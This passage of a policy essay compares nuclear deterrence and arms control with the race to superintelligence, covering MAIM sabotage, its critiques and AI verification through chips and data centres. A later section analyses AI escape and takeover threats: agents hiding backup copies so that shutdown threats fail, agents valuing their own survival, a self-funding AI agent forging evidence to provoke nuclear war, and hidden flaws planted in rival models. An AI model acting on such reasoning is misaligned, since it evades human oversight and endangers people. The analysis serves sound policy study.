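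Many of today's scientists fear that AI might act against its owner, a danger Szilard did not have to consider. This gives the leading state a reason to slow down. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that it might have to pause for six months to make its AI safe. A state two years ahead could do that and stay ahead, but a state two months ahead would lose its lead unless its rival paused too. Warnings about a rival, however, encourage governments to speed up, as Szilard's first one did.

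### The case for the comparison

Aschenbrenner's best reply to people who see no sign of a government AI project is that the Manhattan Project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort did not begin until that December. The absence of a government AI project in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that there will not be one in 2028.

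Both projects also involve a small group of researchers who depend on enormous, expensive industrial plants, which a rival cannot build quickly even if it knows the science. Of the similarities between the projects, this one most supports the idea that a lead would last, although China builds power stations much faster than the United States does.

Some writers think the comparison understates the change AI will bring. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, borrows Aschenbrenner's analogy between AI and the step from atomic to hydrogen bombs. The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima seven years earlier. Zweibelson expects a similar jump when AI surpasses human intelligence, and doubts that a state without such AI could defend itself. But the hydrogen bomb did not give the United States a longer lead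 than the atomic bomb had. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955, three years after the American test.

### A second nuclear age

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Paul Bracken (2026), a retired Yale professor, uses nuclear history to examine how AI will change rivalry among states that already have nuclear weapons. He is less concerned with who builds superintelligence first. He expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous whatever policy any one country adopts, because AI is connecting new kinds of weapons, nuclear weapons have become more important again, and more countries have access to advanced technology. He also thinks that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy it or find a counter.

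Bracken's main example is the tracking of mobile targets. American car insurers offer discounts to drivers who install a phone app that records their speed, their routes and how often they turn left. The insurer can use this data to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Bracken expects armed forces to follow missiles and leaders in a similar way, by combining data from satellites, drones and hacked phones. But these drivers agree to be tracked, and a missile crew can leave its phones behind and vary its routes.

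Bracken's view that advantages are brief fits AI better than the four-year monopoly does, because software is easy to copy. But even a brief advantage can matter. The United States could follow many Soviet missile submarines for years before the Soviet navy adapted. Rehman also expects leads to be short, and hard to measure while they last. He thinks this uncertainty could drive an arms race but also make leaders less willing to strike first, both of which happened during the Cold War.

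## Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

A state that fears a rival's superintelligence could undermine its nuclear deterrent might try to stop the rival from building it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang 2025), published in March 2025, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter projects aimed at AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, is now Meta's AI chief.

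### How sabotage might produce restraint

A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it could use it to dominate other states, perhaps with weapons that defeat their nuclear deterrents. If the rival lost control, the AI itself might threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no great power would wait to find out which would happen.

They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. A state with a lead of only a few months could then pull so far ahead that its rivals would never catch up.

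The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government might start by secretly interfering with the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and then physically attack data centres or their power supply. The most extreme step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step would show the rival what the government won't tolerate and give it time to back down.

A state that expects sabotage has less to gain from racing ahead, and the threat gives other states leverage to demand inspections. In their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even a state determined to continue would have to spend time and money protecting its project. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until governments could agree on something more stable.

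According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the system is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues add other conditions. Governments should discuss which projects they would consider intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services, and they should not protect their own projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a provocation.

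To meet that last condition, governments would have to leave one of their most valuable industries exposed. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that a supporter of MAIM might even want AI companies to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. But weak security would also make powerful models easier to steal, including by people no government wants to have them.

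### MAIM and MAD compared

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | The attacker's society | The rival's AI project, and possibly more |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether it can see the forbidden act | Satellites and radars detect missiles within minutes | Spies and satellites can see data centres but may miss better software |
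| Whether the threshold is clear | Yes, a nuclear attack | No, though fully automated AI research is one candidate |
| Whether the target can recover | Not for decades, if at all | Probably, by restoring saved work and rebuilding data centres |
| Whether the threat still works after the rival succeeds | Yes, if enough weapons survive | Probably not |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven features that make MAD work. They judge that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and a shared understanding of the rules, and doubt that it has the other three.

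The last row of the table may matter most. A state with a secure second strike can wait for better evidence of an attack, because it can still retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its chance to stop its rival. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that whoever reached superintelligence first could block the other side's sabotage. That gives each government a reason to hurry its own project and to attack its rival's on weak evidence. Peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Because MAIM makes striking first the policy, Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD".

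Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM does not rely on retaliation. They call it pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But MAIM is usually closer to preventive attack, because the rival need not be about to attack anyone. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, analyses the race in those terms. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that sole possession of superintelligence is an imminent threat. That is true only if its owner could turn it into decisive weapons very quickly.

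Attacks on nuclear programmes are therefore better precedents. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret programme. Stuxnet slowed Iran's enrichment of uranium but did not end it. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The closest case involving a nuclear-armed target is the Soviet Union's threat to attack China in 1969, which it never carried out. These cases suggest that states will sabotage a rival's weapons research but are more careful when the rival can retaliate, and that the effect may be temporary.

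None of this shows that MAIM would fail. Hendrycks and Khoja say they use MAD mainly to explain the idea, and that their case depends on the features of AI. But if MAIM works so differently, the long peace under MAD is not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

Nuclear deterrence also complicates MAIM. The threatened state has the strongest reason to attack a rival's AI project if superintelligence would destroy its second strike. Yet while it is deciding whether to attack, the leading state's nuclear weapons still deter it. If superintelligence could not overcome a second strike, the threatened state could protect its territory and government without sabotage, and would have less reason to risk a war.

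### Whether losing the project is enough of a penalty

In the first detailed critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one that continues and is sabotaged.

Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state, and continuing would cost it another 5. If the only penalty is losing the project, continuing pays whenever the chance of success, s, is above 5 per cent:

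100s − 5 > 0

Now suppose that the rival would also do 50 worth of damage to other things if the project failed. Continuing then pays only if

100s − 50(1 − s) − 5 > 0

which requires a chance of success above about 37 per cent. The wider threat is a much stronger deterrent, but it's also much closer to a threat of war.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion in David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper describes MAIM as deterrence by denial, meaning a threat to make the project fail. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project, and expects governments that believe their survival is at stake to accept a delay. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment.

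Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival, because gradual escalation would make the rival's intentions clearer and having to protect its project would slow it down. They also expect governments to avoid the riskiest methods if they know those methods are the most likely to provoke sabotage. These aims are more modest than preventing any bid for dominance, and easier to defend.

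### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are easier to watch than improvements in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

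The opposite mistake is possible too. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and American officials might conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance. An intelligence agency recognises 90 per cent of the real bids but also misreads 10 per cent of the ordinary projects. The chance that a project it identifies as a bid really is one would be only

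0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32

If the government sabotaged every project that the agency identified, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

Arnold adds that AI work may be spread across many companies and sites, and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent measuring a rival's progress can steal its methods. If each side thinks it may be attacked whenever it looks close to success, it has a reason to hide its progress or attack first.

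Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. The fear and the spying would exist either way, but a formal policy of sabotage would also give officials prepared plans and a reason to use them. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Inspections would help, but Abecassis thinks the way Hendrycks and colleagues propose to get them is circular. A government would threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, yet it would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with ordinary espionage and negotiate verification later.

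### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at AI research done by thousands of AI systems with no people involved. He expects this stage to last months before it produces superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. Abecassis thinks the stage could be much shorter, and that a line so close to the danger leaves almost no room for error.

A government could also approach the line gradually, without any single step that would justify a war. Training a model to write ordinary software also makes it better at AI research, and developers can keep improving it after training. AI already does a large share of the work at leading AI companies, so it would be hard to say when this automation became a bid for dominance.

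Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But a nationwide power cut is obvious, while a rival's software may cross an equally vague line without anyone outside the laboratory noticing.

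Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could monitor both more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

### How much damage sabotage would do

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy to disrupt. The biggest data centres use so much power and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains.

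In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and the sites were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Cheap weapons can therefore put a data centre out of action for at least six months. But these were cloud-computing sites within reach of a country already at war. An attacker trying to stop American AI development would have to hit many more sites, much farther away, and Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

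Partial damage causes only a limited delay. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably affected about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Suppose an AI project needs a year's work from all its computers, and sabotage disables 11 per cent of them throughout. The project would take

12 / 0.89 ≈ 13.5 months

An attacker would have to keep a third of a rival AI project's computers out of action to delay it by six months. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so if someone corrupts it, they can return to the last good version. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

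A delay could still be enough for one of MAIM's purposes. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a six-month delay to American work would let China catch up if its own work continued. But if both countries sabotaged each other and China's work slowed to half speed, China would need a year to close the gap. A delay would also do little to reduce the danger of losing control of an AI, unless researchers used the time to make it safer.

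Sabotage might work without destroying anything. Delaney suggests that China could insert a hidden flaw into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The American government might then be unwilling to rely on the model for military decisions, especially for a disarming strike.

### The risk of war

Sabotage between nuclear powers could lead to a war that neither wanted. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might accept an American superintelligence rather than risk that response. They also note that governments regard training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this view to change as officials come to see the danger, and argue that MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

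Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the whole sequence is, on the assumption that the United States is ahead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down:

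0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American projects and the United States does not back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.17

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that sabotage which could lead to a settlement could also easily lead to war. By Delaney's estimates, sabotage ends in restraint in three cases out of five.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing, but they warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and openly attacking a nuclear power.

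### Protecting AI projects instead

RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also hide, disperse and defend its own projects, keep up in AI, and prepare its society for attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) recommends a similar approach, along with new ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

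Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no state suddenly finds itself at another's mercy. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing has so far acted as though such a moment were near. Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, which is a reason to be less confident that the present situation will last, but this is far from the sudden leap that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

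Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and Khoja about whether a well-protected AI project would calm a rival or frighten it. Mazarr compares such a project to a secure nuclear arsenal. Hiding a submarine protects a state's ability to retaliate without making it much better at striking first. An AI project is different because its research could improve either ability, by producing a better decoy or a way to find every enemy submarine. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as evidence of hostile intent.

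### Whether an AI system could be deterred

All these proposals assume that governments make the decisions. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) also gives the AI a role. It proposes that states publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence, with a penalty larger than the offender's gain. A future superintelligence with roughly human values would then know how humanity wanted it to treat the state that built it. Unlike MAIM's threat of sabotage, this threat would remain after a rival had built superintelligence. But a government that broke the agreement would probably try to train its AI to ignore the agreement.

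The political scientist Seva Gunitsky doubts that nuclear theory has much to offer for dealing with an AI that had escaped human control. Deterrence works on states because they have territory, people and industry to lose, and an AI has none of these. People could threaten to shut it down, but the threat would work only if the AI expected them to carry it out and cared about continuing to exist.

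Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that neither can be taken for granted. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes how a swarm of poorly monitored OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of agents that summer systematically investigated their own mortality, and that some agents sacrificed themselves for others. Threatening to shut down a single agent would have little effect if it put the group's goal first, though threatening the goal might work better.

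Backups weaken the threat further. Suppose an AI values success in some forbidden action at 10 and its own survival at 100, and has an even chance of being caught. With no backup, it expects to gain 5 and lose 50, so the threat deters it. Now suppose it has hidden ten copies, and people would find each one with a probability of 75 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that they would find all ten is

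0.75^10 ≈ 0.06

The expected loss falls from 50 to about 3, which is less than the expected gain. This reasoning underlies the suggestion, in the debate over disarming strikes, that AI systems might accept losses no human government would. But as long as AI depends on human industry, a large nuclear war could destroy the chips and electricity it needs to run, however many copies survived.

Gunitsky thinks the relationship between governments and their armies is a better guide. A government needs an army strong enough to defend it, but a strong army can overthrow it. Rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones and divide the command, which makes the army less effective. Limiting what an AI may do involves a similar trade-off. Civilian control of an army also takes constant effort, and Gunitsky expects that controlling AI will too. On this view, people would rely more on supervising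 an AI and restricting its access to weapons and networks than on threatening it.

### An AI that provokes a war

Even an AI with no access to nuclear weapons might start a nuclear war. Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party draws two nuclear states into a conflict. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, suggests that the third party could be an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own computing. Such an agent would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on any single company's computers.

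In Panda's examples, the agent could pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border. It could spend years posing online as a reliable analyst of one country's missiles, then, during a crisis, publish false evidence that the country had moved its warheads. Or it could send one government forged messages from the other. It might start a crisis to distract two nuclear states that were about to restrict the computers it relied on, even if war was not its goal.

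The agent would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which could destroy those computers. But it might misjudge how far a crisis would go, as governments have. Intelligence agencies could check the agent's claims against satellites and other sources, much as officers checked the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. Checking would be harder if the agent took over an account the agencies had trusted for years, or if they had only minutes to do it.

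MAIM could make this kind of provocation easier. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. But if the United States and China were secretly sabotaging each other's data centres, each would suspect the other whenever one of its own failed. An AI agent could then attack a data centre and leave the two governments blaming each other. Panda notes that even a government that identified the agent might believe its rival was controlling it.

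## What nuclear arms control suggests for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats of sabotage would eventually give way to negotiated limits on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while they were enemies, but only when each could check the other's compliance and both expected to gain. An agreement about AI could limit AI itself, for example by capping the computing power anyone may use to train a model. It could instead limit what threatens a country's ability to retaliate, such as interceptors, submarine tracking and attacks on command networks.

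### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs. A government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed an international authority to control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Its plan relied on openness and cooperation, not immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country be able to veto that punishment.

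Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order, so the United States would have disarmed before it could check anything. Both countries would have gained by avoiding an arms race, but the talks had failed by the end of 1946.

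*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that any one of several causes would have been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, so a better-designed plan would probably have failed too. By the middle of 1946, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had for international control. A state ahead in AI would face the same argument over who gives up what first.

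### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, has a narrower aim. It lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and commits its other members not to acquire them. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology. The other members also get some assurance that their neighbours are not building a bomb.

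These members must declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so they know how large a loss they need to detect.

Early inspections focused on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at secret ones. Governments then gave inspectors wider access. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, either under the NPT or between Washington and Moscow, though that record would not include cheating that went undetected.

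The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because many members care more about keeping nuclear weapons from their neighbours than about having their own, and some have a nuclear-armed ally. It did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the closest precedent for an agreement that protects each side's ability to retaliate. It allowed each superpower to defend two areas, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. It also banned interceptors in orbit. These limits made each side more confident that its surviving missiles would get through, and neither had to pay for a nationwide defence that the other could overwhelm with more missiles.

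Satellites were enough to check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. The treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and Russia was by then too weak to make leaving seem risky. In 2018 President Putin presented new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo and the Burevestnik cruise missile, as a response to the American withdrawal. The treaty lasted 30 years, but it could not stop a member from leaving once the balance of power had changed.

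### Limits on missiles and warheads

The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear forces, also agreed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers in silos and on submarines. Satellites could count these too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, many of them on mobile launchers. This made compliance harder to check, so the treaty needed inspectors.

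New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, while covers hid the warheads' design. Each side got a more reliable picture of the other's forces and had less reason to build more of its own as insurance.

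In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, although it left out short-range weapons and some of Russia's new ones, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready. The verification methods had worked, but they could not continue once relations collapsed.

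### What inspectors might learn

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn how to attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq blocked inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors could also have learned how his bodyguards protected him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States took Iraq's resistance as evidence that it still had something to hide.

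A simplified version of their model shows how much checking an agreement needs. A state that complies gets a reward R, such as concessions from its rival. Cheating costs k and has a chance p of producing a new weapon worth G before the rival can react. If the weapon isn't ready, the rival has a chance d of noticing the attempt. The cheat loses the reward if the rival notices or if the weapon is finished, so it complies when

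R × [p + d(1 − p)] ≥ pG − k

With R = 20, G = 100 and k = 1, the rival needs a 39 per cent chance of noticing an unfinished attempt if cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success, and a 94 per cent chance if cheating has a 20 per cent chance of success. The faster a state could build a decisive weapon, the more intrusive inspections must be, and the more they are likely to reveal.

The INF negotiators found a way to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower access, including a sensor at one missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026),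 the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside but carried different numbers of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from a few well-chosen cases, and other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Vaynman herself argues in her book *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible (summarised in New Books Network, 2026). The INF Treaty fits both explanations, because Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and Soviet leaders then decided that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than endanger them.

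### Chips, data centres and model weights

AI combines parts that are easy to track with parts that are almost impossible to track.

| | How hard it is to track | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Few plants make bomb material, and inspectors can weigh and measure it | Plant designs and commercial secrets |
| AI chips | Few factories make them, but companies have already sold millions | How much computing power a state has, and where |
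| Data centres | Satellites can find large ones, but small ones look like ordinary buildings | Models, data and military work |
| Model weights | Anyone with access can copy them in hours | The model itself |

Tracking new chips is the most promising place to start, because production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

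The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips worldwide, public information links nearly 16 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it uses 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, but one with the computing power of 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

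How much a hidden data centre matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training runs. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 calculations. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a cheat would take the following times to reach each limit.

| Limit on training | With 10,000 hidden chips | With 100,000 hidden chips |
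|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 calculations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 calculations | 8 years | 10 months |

Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of enforcing the highest limit and little chance of enforcing the lowest. But a high limit may not stay useful for long. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model threefold every year, a model that once took 10^27 calculations would take about 10^25 after four years. Nuclear inspectors have never had this problem, because the energy a gram of plutonium can release doesn't increase over time.

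Inspectors would also have to find out what known data centres are doing without seeing their secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves. The fingerprint would conceal the data, as covers concealed warheads under New START, but the owner could later have to show that its declared work accounts for all of it.

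*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance that could back one another up. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. If each method had an even chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violation would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time. But the technical methods still need a lot of development, and on the same assumptions the other three alone would miss one violation in eight. The methods are also not fully independent, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews.

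*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* rates on-site inspections of data centres as feasible now, though they require many staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Much more capable AI might also help a cheat defeat the monitoring equipment, and Scher and Thiergart think this danger would be very hard to rule out.

Of the inputs to AI, model weights are the least like fissile material, because inspectors could never prove that a state had deleted its last copy of a model. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a state that wanted to automate AI research in secret would need both unmonitored chips and a capable model, and companies probably could not keep their models from a well-resourced government. An agreement would therefore have to concentrate on the chips.

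Limits on AI would also affect a large part of the economy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones and when it is deeply embedded in both armies and the economy. AI fits both descriptions. The same data centre might serve a bank and simulate decoys for the navy.

### Limits on threats to retaliation

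An agreement could instead cover interceptors, which are much easier to count because other countries' radars would detect their launch into orbit. Stopping one more solid-fuel missile could take as many as 3,600 extra interceptors, so a hidden force of 100 would be nearly useless. A force of 3,600 would be hard to hide, although a state might try to disguise the interceptors as ordinary satellites.

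Small violations also mattered little under New START, because a hundred extra warheads would have added about 6 per cent to a force of 1,550 without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear weapons add less strategic value once a state has a secure second strike, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A cap on AI would therefore need much stricter checking than a cap on interceptors.

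Submarine tracking would be harder to limit. Governments could agree not to follow one another's missile submarines, or to keep attack submarines out of certain waters. But to prove a violation, a state might have to reveal where its own submarine had been and how sensitive its sensors were. Such an agreement might still discourage routine trailing in peacetime, when most of the danger comes from a surprise attack.

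Satellites can help an attacker track mobile launchers, but arms control depends on satellites too, so banning better sensors would make treaties harder to check. Coe and Vaynman expect better sensing to make agreements easier, since a state that can count its rival's weapons from space has less need to send inspectors. The same AI that helps an attacker find launchers could therefore help a government confirm that its rival has not built more of them.

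A ban on attacking command networks would be the hardest to verify. Nobody can count hidden malware, and no government would let a rival search its nuclear network for it. A promise not to break into these networks would still give governments an agreed rule to point to if they found an intrusion and could tell who was behind it.

Limits of this kind could make a lead in AI less frightening, because the leading state would have to visibly break a limit before it could use some of the most threatening weapons. They would not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI, or restrict software that finds launchers in images a state already has.

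### Whether the leading state would sign

Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap interceptors, satellite constellations or the computing power used for military research. But he doubts that the leading state would join, because only its rival would gain. He adds that arms control has worked only when both sides bore similar burdens.

The INF Treaty shows that a state with the larger force may agree to give up more weapons if it fears the smaller force enough. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles under the treaty, and the United States about 850. Moscow accepted the larger cut partly because the American missiles in West Germany could reach important Soviet targets within minutes.

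A state ahead in AI could make a similar calculation. Suppose that racing gives it a 60 per cent chance of dominance worth 100, but also a chance q of a nuclear war that would cost it 1,000. A treaty would be worth 20. Racing is better only if

0.6 × 100 − 1,000q > 20

which means that q must be below 4 per cent. If the leaders think the race is more dangerous than that, they should sign. They might also sign if they expect spies to erase their lead, or if they need time to make their AI safe. Pimpale's claim holds for a government that is confident of keeping its lead and does not much fear war or losing control. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows that a government can reach that view long after signing.

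In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use its lead to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting its safety rules, as it did with nuclear energy. But the NPT was not the work of a single dominant state. The United States drafted it with the Soviet Union, and five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time it opened for signature in 1968. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence first rather than start a preventive war.

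### Whether breakout would be too easy

Aschenbrenner also thinks that any agreement to slow down would be unstable, because a state could break out by abandoning the limits and racing to superintelligence before its rival caught up. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, easy breakout does not rule out a deal if inspections are perfect and reveal nothing else of military value. A state that broke the agreement would gain no more than it would have without one, and until then both sides would have saved the cost of the race.

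The argument is strongest for open breakout. If a state expelled the inspectors and switched its chips back on, its rival would know at once and could do the same. Secret breakout is more dangerous, but the head start would last only until the rival found out. METR has measured the length of tasks that AI can complete growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a month's head start would let the cheating state's AI complete tasks about 1.2 times as long as its rival's AI could. If research sped up fivefold, they would be about 2.6 times as long. China is perhaps six months behind already, so even an agreement that missed some cheating might leave it less exposed than it is now.

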